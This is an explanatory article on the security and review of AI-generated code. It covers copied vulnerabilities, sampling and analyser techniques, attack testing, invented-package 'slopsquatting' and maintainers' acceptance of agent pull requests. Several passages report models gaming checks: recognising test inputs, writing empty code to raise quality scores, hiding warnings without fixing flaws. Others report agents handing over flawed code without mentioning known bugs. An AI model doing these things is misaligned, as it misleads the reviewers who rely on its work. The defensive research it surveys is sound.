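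The agents seem to copy particular patterns rather than become careless in general. Flaws of a kind that could not occur in the new web application had little consistent effect on it. When Sun and colleagues asked three agents to explain their vulnerable C and C++ code, about three-quarters of the explanations mentioned following similar code elsewhere in the project. Models can be wrong about why they made a choice, but these explanations are consistent with the experiment. Telling the agents to follow the project's style, a common instruction, made them copy insecure code more often.

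Models often introduced flaws despite having the relevant knowledge. When asked whether the code they had just written contained any bugs, the three agents identified the flaw 64% to 76% of the time. They had rarely mentioned it when handing over the work, and GPT-6 Astra never had. In the Checkmarx-funded study, models sometimes described the right defence in their plans and then left it out of the code.

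Yu and colleagues found a smaller effect from a single bad example. They used 145 tasks based on real vulnerabilities and controlled which parts of the project each model received. For 74 of these, they could add an existing piece of code with the same weakness. Adding it raised the share of working but vulnerable programs by 6.3 percentage points, even though the model could also see code that showed the correct protection. Adding the same amount of irrelevant code raised the share by 0.6 points.

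Secure examples in a project help a model only if they are included in its input. One task involved a program that reads GIF images and crashes if an image has a width of zero. The code for other image formats in the same project already checked for this. GPT-5.4 wrote a similar check every time it was given one of the existing ones. When it was given other parts of the project instead, it always wrote code that worked but was vulnerable.

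Agents that searched the projects themselves often missed the existing security protections. Yu and colleagues recorded 1,305 runs, and the agents opened the relevant protection in only 27% to 36% of them. About 71% of their searches used terms related to the program's function, such as a file format, and 9% used terms related to security. Among runs that found and used the protection, 34.5% ended in secure code, compared with 12.7% of runs that never found it. Some of this difference may arise because protections are easier to find in easier tasks.

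If a project accepts code with a copied flaw, later agents have another bad example to follow. Sun and colleagues warn that flaws could accumulate this way, and found that five insecure examples had more influence than one. But they studied only one addition at a time, so they did not measure how quickly a project would deteriorate or whether ordinary repairs would keep up.

### Confidence, and the comparison with human programmers

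People who use these models may not notice that the code is vulnerable. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, which Kadam summarises, participants with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant was much weaker than current agents, so the difference in security may have changed. The false confidence could well have grown, since users have less reason to look closely at code that works nearly every time.

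People write vulnerable code too, and the models learned their mistakes from human programmers. LSCBench consists entirely of vulnerabilities in existing software, so the original version of every program in it would score zero for security. An agent that gets a quarter of these tasks right has done better than the programmers whose code it replaced. But this comparison is unfair to people, because the researchers selected only cases in which someone had made a mistake.

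Asare and colleagues compared Copilot with human programmers more directly. They recreated situations in which programmers had introduced vulnerabilities into C and C++ projects and let Copilot write the code. According to Kadam, Copilot reproduced the flaw more often than the later repair, though less consistently than a human developer would. This comparison is also weakened by including only cases in which a person had made the mistake. Copilot may also have seen some of the repairs during training.

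A fair comparison of programmers and models would give both the same new tasks, the same instructions and the same time to test their work. Neither Santos de Moura's team nor Wu's did this. Perry's experiment comes closest because it included a group working without an assistant, but it measured how an assistant affected people, not what an agent writes by itself. There is strong evidence that models often write vulnerable code, but only weak evidence that they do so more often than professional programmers.

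## Checks that catch vulnerabilities and invented packages

No single check finds every kind of flaw, so a team that uses generated code needs several. These are the main steps, in the order a team would use them:

| Step | What it catches or prevents | What it misses | How unsafe code can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the security requirements | Flaws that arise because nobody asked for protection | Requirements that nobody thought of | The model describes a protection but leaves it out |
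| Supply safe interfaces | Flaws that the project's own functions already prevent | Rules that nobody has written down | The code calls the safe function but ignores its answer |
| Generate several programs and select one | Occasional mistakes | Mistakes that all the programs share | The selection rewards a low warning count |
| Run functional tests | Broken programs | Most attacks | The code recognises the test inputs |
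| Run a static analyser | Familiar unsafe patterns | Missing permission checks, unfamiliar patterns | The code hides the pattern |
| Test with attack inputs | Weaknesses that the attacks trigger | Weaknesses that nobody tested for | The code blocks only the tested input |
| Verify dependencies | Invented, unapproved or suspicious packages | Malicious code in a trusted package | An attacker registers the package name first |

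### Requirements and safe interfaces

A general request for secure code has unpredictable effects. On LSCBench, it nearly doubled how often GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that was both working and secure. In Kadam's tests on CWEval, with one attempt per task, a short instruction naming the desired quality lowered that rate by 1 to 9 percentage points for three models and raised it by 11 for a fourth.

A specific requirement is more useful because someone can test it. For the village hall booking website, a team might write that only an administrator or the person who made a booking may cancel it. This specifies whose cancellations the model's code should refuse, and a tester can try to cancel someone else's booking.

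The model also needs access to the protections the project already has. Yu and colleagues classified their 145 tasks by what a secure solution required. General features of the language were enough for 41 tasks, while 67 required a function from the project and 37 depended on a project-specific rule. In the medical records program OpenEMR, for instance, code that handles amendments has to check the user's permission by calling `aclCheckCore('patients', 'amendment', ...)`, and a model that has never seen this function is unlikely to generate the right name.

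Context chosen to help the model write working code raised the share of working programs by up to 8.2 percentage points, but the share of secure programs by at most 3.7. Leaving the relevant protection out of the context lowered the secure share by up to 8.1 points, while adding security-related code from another project had almost no effect. Teams should therefore supply the specific functions each task needs. If software retrieves examples automatically, someone also has to control which examples go into the collection. Kadam cites an experiment in which a single poisoned example compromised up to 48% of the generated code.

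### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, a model generates n programs for the same request and software selects one. Kadam's version, mentioned earlier, discards programs that fail the example tests in the prompt, then ranks the rest by their static analyser results.

Suppose a model writes four versions of `find_user`, the function from the previous section that looks up a website's users. One crashes, two join the visitor's text to the database query, and one keeps them separate. The tests eliminate the version that crashes, and the warnings place the safe version above the other two. If all four had joined the text to the query, selection would not have helped.

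This simple method is an important baseline because many techniques for improving code call the model several times. If a technique uses four calls and beats a single attempt, the extra calls may explain the gain. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of such techniques, published between July 2021 and October 2026, and found that few gave the baseline the same number of calls. Only 70 measured any aspect of quality other than the one the technique targeted, such as readability when the technique targeted security. For almost three in ten of the reported improvements, the study did not report whether the code still worked as well as before.

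Kadam also ran security tests on the ten techniques from the HumanEval+ comparison, using four models and giving each technique the same number of calls. The ten were best-of-n and nine others, which included planning, self-criticism, a second copy of the model acting as reviewer, retrieval of examples, feedback from analysers and three kinds of further training. With four calls per task, none of the nine beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error on CWEval or BaxBench, for any model.

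A second experiment compared 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. On average score, 51 beat a single attempt. Compared with best-of-n using about four calls per task, one technique did clearly better on its main target, 22 did clearly worse, and the other 43 were within the margin of error. Even if none of the 66 were really better than best-of-n, one or two would be expected to appear better by chance. The one that appeared better, CodeChain, aims to make code more maintainable, so none of the 29 security techniques clearly beat best-of-n.

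These results come from a single model and may not hold for others, but best-of-n is still worth trying before anything more complicated. More samples do not always help. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of working and secure code on CWEval was 74.9% with one call, 78.2% with four, 74.4% with eight and 86.3% with sixteen, and only the result with sixteen was a clear improvement.

### Why fewer warnings need not mean safer code

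Suppose that an analyser gives a warning whenever a program joins SQL text to a variable with a plus sign. It flags the original `find_user`. A model that has to remove the warning might write this:

```python
QUERY = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '{}'"

def find_user(db, name):
    return db.execute(QUERY.format(name)).fetchall()
```

The plus sign is gone, but the visitor's text still becomes part of the command. Many real analysers recognise this version too, though every analyser has patterns that it misses. The model could also remove the warning like this:

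```python
def find_user(db, name):
    return []
```

This function withstands every attack because it never contacts the database. Here is how the versions compare:

| Version of `find_user` | Warnings | Finds Alice | Withstands the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the text with a plus sign | 1 | Yes | No |
| Inserts the text with `format` | 0 | Yes | No |
| Always returns an empty list | 0 | No | Yes |
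| Keeps the text separate from the query | 0 | Yes | Yes |

Three versions have no warnings, but only the last is acceptable. The team needs both the functional test and the attack to identify it.

Models do find such shortcuts. Kadam describes a model that learned to write empty code or nothing but comments when its training rewarded only quality scores. Functional tests prevent this, but a model can cheat on those too by writing code that recognises the test inputs. GPT-5 did so on 76% of the tasks in a benchmark designed to detect this behaviour. A team should therefore hide some of its tests from the model.

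Feedback from an analyser mainly reduces the analyser's own warnings. In Kadam's version, the model received up to three warnings at a time and revised its code. The software kept a revision only if it passed the example tests and had fewer warnings. The table gives results for the strongest and weakest of the four models, with up to four calls per task except where only one attempt was allowed. The warnings come from a separate set of Python tasks:

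| Model and method | Programs with a security warning | Working and secure on CWEval | Working and secure on BaxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, one attempt | 42.7% | 74.9% | 58.5% |
| Opus 5.5, best of four | 31.2% | 78.2% | 60.5% |
| Opus 5.5, analyser feedback | 13.8% | 79.9% | 61.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, one attempt | 44.9% | 45.0% | 26.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, best of four | 37.8% | 48.1% | 34.0% |
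| gpt-oss-120b, analyser feedback | 16.1% | 53.1% | 30.5% |

Feedback left less than half as many programs with warnings as best-of-n did, but the differences in the last two columns are within the margin of error. Feedback scored slightly higher than best-of-n on CWEval for all four models, so it may have a small real benefit, but it scored lower on BaxBench for three of them. Of the 29 security techniques in the larger comparison, 23 triggered fewer warnings from a rule-based detector than best-of-n did, but only six had a higher rate of working and secure code. An analyser is still worth running because it takes few resources and points to particular lines, but a team shouldn't treat its warning count as a measure of security.

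### Testing with attack inputs

An attack test checks for a harmful effect, such as a memory error or an action the user had no permission to take. A badly written test can reject safe code or accept useless code.

Yu and colleagues checked their tests in ways that a team can copy. They ran each attack on the vulnerable program, where it had to succeed, and on the repaired program, where it had to fail. A reviewer who had not seen the official repairs also wrote different secure solutions, and the tests accepted 143 of 145. They also tried programs that refuse every request, and had to strengthen the functional tests for six tasks before the tests rejected them all.

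Code can also block an attack without removing the weakness:

```python
if name == "' OR '1'='1":
    return []
```

With these lines, the original `find_user` withstands the attack from the previous section but not `' OR '2'='2`. Each attack test should therefore include several variations, preferably ones that the model has not seen.

### Whether models can judge their own code

A model that could reliably identify which of its programs were secure would save work. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next. Each model wrote 12,000 programs for 100 Python tasks and then estimated the chance that each program was secure. A program counted as secure only if it passed the functional tests and withstood an attack. A model is well calibrated if, for example,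 about 80% of the programs it rates as 80% likely to be secure are secure.

All three models were overconfident. GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence differed from the actual results by an average of 46 percentage points, Qwen3-Coder-Next's by 41 and Gemini's by 25. GPT-4o-mini gave 33.9% of its programs a rating of at least 80% even though they were not secure. Only about 14% of its programs were secure, so at least 70% of its highly rated programs were not, even if it rated every secure program highly. The same calculation gives at least 86% for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

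Elsewhere, the paper gives a much lower share of highly rated but insecure programs for the same tasks, at 16.9% for GPT-4o-mini and 9.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Even by these figures, more than half of the highly rated programs from both models would have failed.

The share rose to between 70% and 83% when the models had to repair vulnerabilities in real projects. Part of the increase came from repairs that did not build, which also counted as insecure. But even when the repairs built, the models were less well calibrated than on the short tasks.

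The models were also poor at repairing their own code. Siddiq and colleagues adjusted the confidence ratings to match results on other tasks, selected programs with low adjusted ratings, and gave the model up to three attempts to fix each one. Only 0% to 2.4% became secure. The repairs broke about 70% of the working programs from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Coder-Next. None of the models fixed a flaw that required replacing an unsafe function. They usually kept the function and added superficial checks around it.

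Newer models may do better, since the agents that Sun and colleagues questioned usually found the flaw in their own code. Asking a model to look for flaws is worthwhile, and its answers can help a team decide what to examine first, but a high rating is not a reason to skip the other checks. Running the functional tests before asking for a rating also helps. Removing programs that did not work reduced the calibration error by 31% to 39% in the study by Siddiq and colleagues.

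### Training aimed at security

Secure and insecure programs often differ by only a few tokens. In `find_user`, for example, the main differences are the question mark in the query and how the code passes the name. Ordinary fine-tuning averages the loss over the whole program, so these tokens have little influence. According to Kadam, training methods such as SVEN and SafeCoder therefore concentrate on the parts that differ.

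Such training can reduce warnings without making working code much safer. Kadam used reinforcement learning to train two Gemma models, rewarding programs that passed their tests and had no warnings. Compared with best-of-four sampling from the untrained models, the share of programs with a security warning fell from 35.6% to 27.7% for one model and from 38.3% to 28.9% for the other. On CWEval, the share of code that both worked and was secure rose by only 0.8 and 2.8 points, within the margin of error. Kadam also cites a re-evaluation that found earlier methods often reduced the rate of code that was both safe and correct by 14% to 54%.

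Qwen3-Coder-Next's training included some tasks with security tests, but its results do not show whether those tasks helped. Only 6.2% of its programs both worked and were secure, the lowest share among the three models that Siddiq and colleagues tested, mainly because only 14% passed the functional tests. Of those that passed, about 44% were secure, compared with 39% for GPT-4o-mini and 31% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. To measure the effect of the security tasks, researchers would have to compare versions of the same model trained with and without them.

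### Invented packages

Most programs depend on packages, which are collections of code that other people have published. Python programmers usually install them from the PyPI registry, and JavaScript programmers from npm. Anyone can publish a package under an unused name. A language model sometimes invents a plausible package name, and the command to install that package fails because it doesn't exist. But an attacker can look for names that models often invent and publish malicious code under one of them. The same command then installs the attacker's package, which may run its code immediately. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

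*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models invent packages. The researchers gave 16 models programming questions from Stack Overflow and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages. The models wrote 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. The researchers collected package names from installation commands and from each model's answers about which packages the code or task required, then compared the names with lists of existing packages.

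Of 2.23 million package names, 19.7% did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Code Llama was among the worst:

| Model | Invented Python packages | Invented JavaScript packages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Code Llama 7B | 26.1% | 35.7% |
| Code Llama 13B | 18.0% | 28.6% |
| Code Llama 34B | 21.1% | 34.6% |
| Code Llama 34B – Python | 21.0% | – |

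An attacker benefits most from names that a model invents repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. The same name came back in all ten repeats for 43% of the requests and in none for 39%. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package's name, so most were not simple misspellings. Another 8.7% of the Python names belonged to real JavaScript packages.

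The strongest open models have since caught up with commercial ones. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same questions to five newer models. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they named did not exist, and the figure for the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 was 4.8%. The comparison with 2024 is approximate because Churilov took names only from installation commands and import statements. Even so, the newer models do not seem much better than GPT-4 Turbo was. The study did not cover agents that can look packages up.

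Other models still have high rates. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, including some with only 1.3 or 1.5 billion parameters. Someone who runs a small model locally should therefore check its package names especially carefully.

### Documented cases

Researchers have shown that people install packages with invented names. Willison describes in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* how Bar Lanyado noticed that models repeatedly recommended a nonexistent Python package called `huggingface-cli`. Lanyado published a harmless package with that name, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of those downloads may have come from automated systems that copy or scan new packages.

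Invented names can also spread between agents. According to Aikido, a security company, the name `react-codeshift` first appeared in a set of 47 model-written instruction files for coding agents. It combines the names of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Aikido researcher Charlie Eriksen registered the name in January 2026 before an attacker could. DZone reports that copies of the instructions spread the name to 237 GitHub repositories and that agents tried to install the package.

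Malware has also appeared under such names. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, had become real packages within six months, and at least one of them contained malware. Models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had already found and removed malware. However, there is no documented case among these of a programmer's computer being infected because of a model's suggestion.

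### Verifying dependencies

Developers can make models invent fewer packages. Spracklen and colleagues reduced Code Llama 7B's rate of invented packages from 26.3% to 13.4% by adding descriptions of relevant packages to the prompt, and to 10.3% by fine-tuning the model on valid names. The same fine-tuning reduced a DeepSeek model's rate from 16.1% to 2.7%, but also lowered its HumanEval score from 51.4% to 25.3%. *PackMonitor* (2026) instead checks package names while the model is generating them.

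Checking whether a package exists is not enough, because an attacker may already have registered the name. A team can combine several stronger checks, and should complete the first two before anyone installs the package:

- An allow-list contains the packages that the team has approved. The installer rejects everything else, including invented names. However, an approved package can later become malicious if an attacker takes over its owner's account.
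- For a package that is not on the list, someone should check its age, owner and past versions, and look for malware reports. The safest way to find the right package is to follow a link from the project's official website. A package that appeared last week under an unknown owner deserves suspicion, but an attacker can also register a name and wait.
- A lock file records the exact version of every package and usually a fingerprint of its contents, so that later installations use the same code. This protects against unexpected changes but not against a package that was malicious when the team first added it.

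The name in a program's import statement may also differ from the package's name. For example, a Python program containing `import yaml` normally needs the package `PyYAML`. In an earlier version of the study, Churilov mistook 26 correct import statements for names that all five models had invented. An agent that guesses the package name from the import statement can install the wrong package even when the code is correct. Agents that can install packages should work in an isolated environment without passwords or access keys, and a person should approve any new entry in the allow-list or lock file.

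## Reviewing generated code before it is merged

Before a team merges a change, someone other than its author usually reads it and then accepts it, rejects it or asks for revisions. This step, called code review, can find problems that nobody thought to test for. Suppose that an agent adds this function to the village hall's booking website:

```python
def cancel_booking(user, booking_id):
    """Cancel a booking. Users must log in first."""
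    if not user.is_logged_in:
        raise PermissionError("Please log in to cancel a booking.")
    bookings.delete(booking_id)
```

Suppose an agent writes tidy code for cancelling bookings, and the agent's tests pass. A logged-in user can cancel her own booking, and a visitor who hasn't logged in gets an error message. But the code also lets any logged-in user cancel everyone else's bookings. A reviewer who knows that only an administrator or the person who made a booking may cancel it will probably notice the missing check.

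### What review is for, and why generated code strains it

Code review has purposes besides finding defects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) also lists sharing knowledge, introducing newcomers to a project, keeping the team aware of changes, and governance, or control over what enters the code. Reviewers also judge design, such as whether a new function duplicates an existing one. A reviewer who approves a change shares responsibility for it.

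Generated code is harder to review than code written by a colleague. When a colleague writes a function, at least one person understands it and can explain it. There may be no such person for an agent's change, so the team can accumulate "comprehension debt", which is working code that nobody on the team understands. The code's appearance is also a poorer guide to its quality. Clear names and careful comments suggest that a human author took some care, but a model writes them whether or not the logic is right.

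Agents also produce changes faster than people can read them. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, cite a project in which one developer, using an agent, submitted as many pull requests in three days as in the previous three years without one. They also cite data on more than 10,000 developers, in which the time spent reviewing each pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. These teams may differ from others in ways besides their use of AI, so generated code may not account for the whole increase.

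### How often maintainers accept agents' changes

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR had four maintainers of three Python projects review 296 changes by five models, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. Even after an adjustment for disagreement between reviewers, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

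METR had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models' scores from maintainer review were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores.

Some rejected changes did not fix the reported problem, and others broke something else or were poorly written. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Anthropic models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while the human changes had already been through review. The newest models in the study are from 2025, so the exact rates are probably out of date. However, the gap between passing tests and being acceptable remains, since the best model scored below 50%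 on FrontierCode 2.0 in November 2026.

Evidence from real projects comes mainly from AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that agents opened on GitHub. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), it includes a more detailed subset of 33,596 from projects with at least 100 stars. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, selected 9,799 closed pull requests that people had commented on, from projects with at least 500 stars. Maintainers had merged 63% of them. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) used other selection rules and found higher rates for the same agents:

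| Agent | Pull requests in Peralta's sample | Merged | Merged in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 788 | 71.4% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 3,989 | 71.0% | – |
| Claude Code | 213 | 61.0% | – |
| Copilot | 1,429 | 58.7% | 68.0% |
| Devin | 3,380 | 53.6% | 61.6% |

Copilot's rate differs by more than nine points between the two samples, so small differences between agents mean little. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) mentions a separate study in which maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests from Claude Code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that maintainers merged these less often than human-written pull requests by the same authors in the same projects. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that AIDev does not distinguish pull requests that people checked and corrected before submitting from those an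 agent submitted alone.

A rejection doesn't always mean that the code was bad. Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejected pull requests and found a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests, in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work or becoming inactive. The remaining 33.1% showed no reason. Agents also needed help with some of the pull requests that were merged. Of 364 merged pull requests, 28 needed revisions after feedback, and reviewers corrected another 28 themselves. These corrections mostly concerned missing tests, build settings and project conventions.

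### How closely people review them

In Peralta's sample, 79.1% of the merged pull requests showed no sign of revision after review. Some may have needed none, but other evidence suggests that people often look at agents' changes less closely than at human ones. Agarwal and colleagues report that maintainers merge agents' pull requests several times faster than human ones and discuss them less. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. The corresponding figure for human pull requests was 21.5%.

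This may be changing. In the projects that Agarwal and colleagues followed, the share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as the share for human pull requests. But such comparisons depend on how researchers classify the developer who started the agent. Agents' changes receive independent review more often than human ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author seems better for judging oversight, since someone who has just asked for a change is not an independent check on it.

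Reviewing generated code takes people slightly more work than reviewing human code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for generated code. This work is also hard to plan for. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) describes models that used information available when a pull request was opened. They predicted acceptance well, but were only modestly able to predict the number of comments and the time until merging.

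### What happens to the code over time

He and colleagues studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They compared changes in these projects after adoption with changes over the same period in 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor. This removes trends that affected both groups.

Projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the increase was gone after two months. Warnings from static analysers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both stayed higher. Part of the rise in warnings and complexity came from having more code, but complexity increased even after the researchers allowed for the faster pace of work. They also found that the additional warnings and complexity slowed later development.

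The median project in the study had only three contributors, and the programmers used older models. The researchers had to infer when each project adopted Cursor from the first appearance of a Cursor settings file. The results are good evidence that early users accumulated problems faster than they fixed them, but larger teams with stricter review may have done better.

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues studied the same problem experimentally in *SlopCodeBench* (2026). An agent writes a program and then extends it several times as new requirements arrive. At each stage, it sees its existing code but not the conversation in which it wrote that code. In one of the 36 problems, the agent builds a tool that searches Python code, then adds support for JavaScript and C++, and later for Go, Rust and Java. If it wrote rules for Python into every part of the program, each new language requires extensive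 changes.

The researchers measured structural erosion, the concentration of complexity in a few complicated functions. Each function has a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through the function, which is roughly one more than the number of decisions it makes. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds 10. Suppose that a program has ten small functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines, and one large function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines. An agent can add a feature by enlarging the large function or by writing two new ones:

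| State of the program | Mass of the large function | Mass of the small functions | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 12 × √100 = 120 | 10 × 4 × √16 = 160 | 43% |
| Large function grows to a complexity of 20 and 144 lines | 20 × √144 = 240 | 160 | 60% |
| Two new functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines | 120 | 160 + 2 × 4 × √25 = 200 | 38% |

Both versions could pass the same tests, but the next programmer has a harder job with the first.

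Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. Verbosity, the share of lines that were duplicated or matched known wasteful patterns, rose in 75.5%. None of the 15 models completed any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all required tests at 14.8% of stages, or 28.1% when tests from earlier stages were excluded.

The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 human-written Python projects. But people had maintained those projects, whereas nobody reviewed the agents' code between stages, so the experiment mostly shows what happens without review. Asking the agents for good code initially reduced verbosity by up to about a third, but the code then deteriorated just as quickly. A reviewer therefore has to look for growing functions and duplicated code in each change. Kadam found that among 13 more recent models, the more capable ones tended to write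 more maintainable code, so the problem may be smaller now.

### Models as reviewers

Early experiments gave models a limited part of the work. *Exploring the Potential of Llama Models in Automated Code Refinement* (2024), by Caumartin, Qin and colleagues, tested the smallest Code Llama and Llama 2 models on problems that a human reviewer had already found. Each model had to correct the code using the reviewer's comment, such as one pointing out that a setting should default to `False` instead of an empty string. Code Llama, running on ordinary computers, was often comparable to ChatGPT 3.5, though ChatGPT produced the exact correction more often. The models were better at changing existing code than at adding new code.

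Finding problems is harder. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, collected 234 comments by human reviewers and turned each into a test that fails until the problem is fixed. They then gave each automated reviewer's comments to a coding agent and checked whether the agent's revised code passed. Claude Code's comments led to a pass on 32.1% of the tests, Devin's on 24.8%, PR-Agent's on 23.1% and Codex's on 20.1%. Together, the four covered 41.5%.

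These figures understate what the tools can do, because a test may require one particular solution. In one case, Claude Code correctly warned that a text field was too short but suggested a higher limit, while the test required a field with no limit. The tools also find things the human reviewers did not mention. The researchers checked 92 of the tools' comments by hand and considered 84% of them useful.

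A tool whose comments are mostly useful can still miss important defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested automated reviewers on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known defect. The best reviewer found about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. Artificial tests can also overstate how well tools perform. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), five models together scored 0.847 on invented examples but 0.066 on real pull requests, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both defects found and false alarms.

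Newer models may be better, but they still accept many faulty changes. Shen and colleagues gave Claude 5.5 models 90 agent-written changes to Django, all of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. By stricter tests and a later check of the labels, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. The models could read the project and run their own tests, and each reviewed every change at three levels of effort. These are some of the results:

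| Model and effort | Wrong changes accepted, of 55 | Correct changes rejected, of 35 | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 | 4 | $0.008 |

No combination caught much more than half of the wrong changes. More effort helped, but for Opus almost all of the gain came between low and medium. The results may be too pessimistic, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. Two of the researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses such reviews to decide whether code can proceed, so the company had little reason to make the reviews look bad.

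Even a low rate of false alarms matters when most changes are correct. Suppose that 167 of 1,000 changes are wrong, the share that Shen and colleagues calculated for Django changes that pass the original tests. At medium effort, Opus would reject about 88 of the wrong changes and 48 of the 833 correct ones, so more than a third of its rejections would be mistakes. The share of correct changes among those it accepted would rise from 83.3% to 90.9%, a useful gain, but about 79 wrong changes would still be accepted. Repeating a review may give a different answer. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports that 28 of 167 rejections of correct programs became acceptances on a second review.

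### Whether a model misses its own errors

Models differ greatly in how well they recognise their own mistakes. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) had models update old code and then judge whether it still behaved the same way. The models approved 31.7% of the 262 updates that had changed the code's behaviour. Five models approved almost none of their own errors, while five others approved between 20% and 100%. A model that made few errors was not necessarily good at noticing them.

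Using a different model as the reviewer can help, but only if that model is good enough. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had one model solve 116 programming-contest problems and another revise its solutions without running them:

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Solutions fixed | Solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
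| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Claude was the stronger model on these problems. Its reviews improved GPT-5.5's solutions, while GPT-5.5's reviews made Claude's worse. Having Claude write the solutions alone gave slightly better results than either mixed pair and cost about half as much as having it review GPT-5.5's solutions. The damage would probably be smaller in an ordinary review, where the reviewer comments on the code and the author can ignore a mistaken comment.

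In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 model-written texts, a third of which were code. One review by the model that wrote the text and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. The combination was not clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two models. A team that wants a second automated review should choose a strong model and start a new session, so that the reviewing model doesn't see the original model's justifications for its choices.

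### How projects and companies have responded

Programmers disagree about what to do with the extra work. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 blog articles and online discussions, mostly from 2025 and 2026. Some open-source maintainers complain that people send them many poor generated changes and leave them to do the checking. Other programmers want agents to take over review entirely. These sources overrepresent enthusiasts, critics and companies with something to sell, so they show the range of opinion better than how common each view is.

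Many projects have added automated reviewers. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding that automated review has overtaken human review in projects that adopted coding agents. This can be true alongside the return of human review that Agarwal and colleagues observed, because a project can have software comment on every change and still have a person approve it. Some projects instead ban generated contributions or require contributors to disclose them.

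Companies also differ in how much they rely on human review. GitHub's programmers reviewed the Copilot port component by component, while for Bun, Sumner relied mainly on tests and Claude's reviews. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now meet every goal of review, and that people need to check only decisions about architecture, security-critical code in regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. The measurements above do not support this claim for finding defects, since automated reviewers still miss many of them. Automated review also cannot make a person understand the code. But the paper is right that some changes need less human attention than others.

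### How much a team can read

Suppose five programmers each have an agent open two pull requests a day, each with 400 changed lines, which is close to the average of 418 in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. Suppose also each programmer can carefully read 200 lines an hour and has two hours a day for review. The reading speed is an assumption, and a team should measure its own.

- Generated code: 5 × 2 × 400 = 4,000 lines a day
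- Careful reading: 5 × 2 × 200 = 2,000 lines a day

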